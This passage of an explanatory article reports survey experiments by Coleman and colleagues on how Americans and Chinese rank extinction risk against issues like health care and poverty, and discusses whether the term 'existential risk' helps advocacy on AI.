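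Most Americans also thought that something could be done about extinction risk, and 63 per cent agreed that reducing it should be society's highest priority. But when Coleman and colleagues asked a different sample to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. People disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about any other issue.

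Participants said that extinction would have to be much more likely to deserve top priority, with a median threshold of 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. These thresholds are hard to reconcile with any calculation based on expected deaths, since a 5 per cent chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 415 million deaths on average.

The researchers tried to change people's minds in two ways. First, they asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This emphasised how much larger extinction would be, and the median threshold for extinction fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent. Yet these participants gave preventing extinction no more priority over health care, education and other issues than the control group did.

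In the second experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its size. The training didn't change their priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the likelihood of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. They did not closely examine whether participants felt a stronger duty to people who are suffering now, or doubted that extra money would reduce the risk by much. Either would be a sensible reason to rank health care first. The answers also depend on how researchers ask. Participants leaned slightly towards spending on preventing extinction over the other issues in the city experiment, and slightly the other way in the training experiment.

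### Whether the word "existential" helps

The evidence on which term makes people more willing to act is indirect, because nobody seems to have tested "existential risk" against "extinction" or "catastrophe". Coleman and colleagues also leave open whether people would respond differently to a single cause, such as an engineered virus, than to extinction in general.

Talk of extinction has clearly helped draw attention to AI, putting it on the agenda of heads of government in 2023. Hoes and Gilardi found little evidence in their experiments that such talk makes the public indifferent to present harms. But participants in Coleman and colleagues' studies still tended to give higher priority to health care and poverty.

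The word "existential" has another disadvantage, which is that it can refer to lost potential as well as to everyone dying. The most successful public statement avoided the word, and the governments at Bletchley avoided both it and "extinction". Advocates of a particular policy would probably do better to name the danger and say what the government should do about it. Most New Zealanders in Kerr, Boyd and Wilson's survey supported specific plans without having to rank human survival above hospitals.
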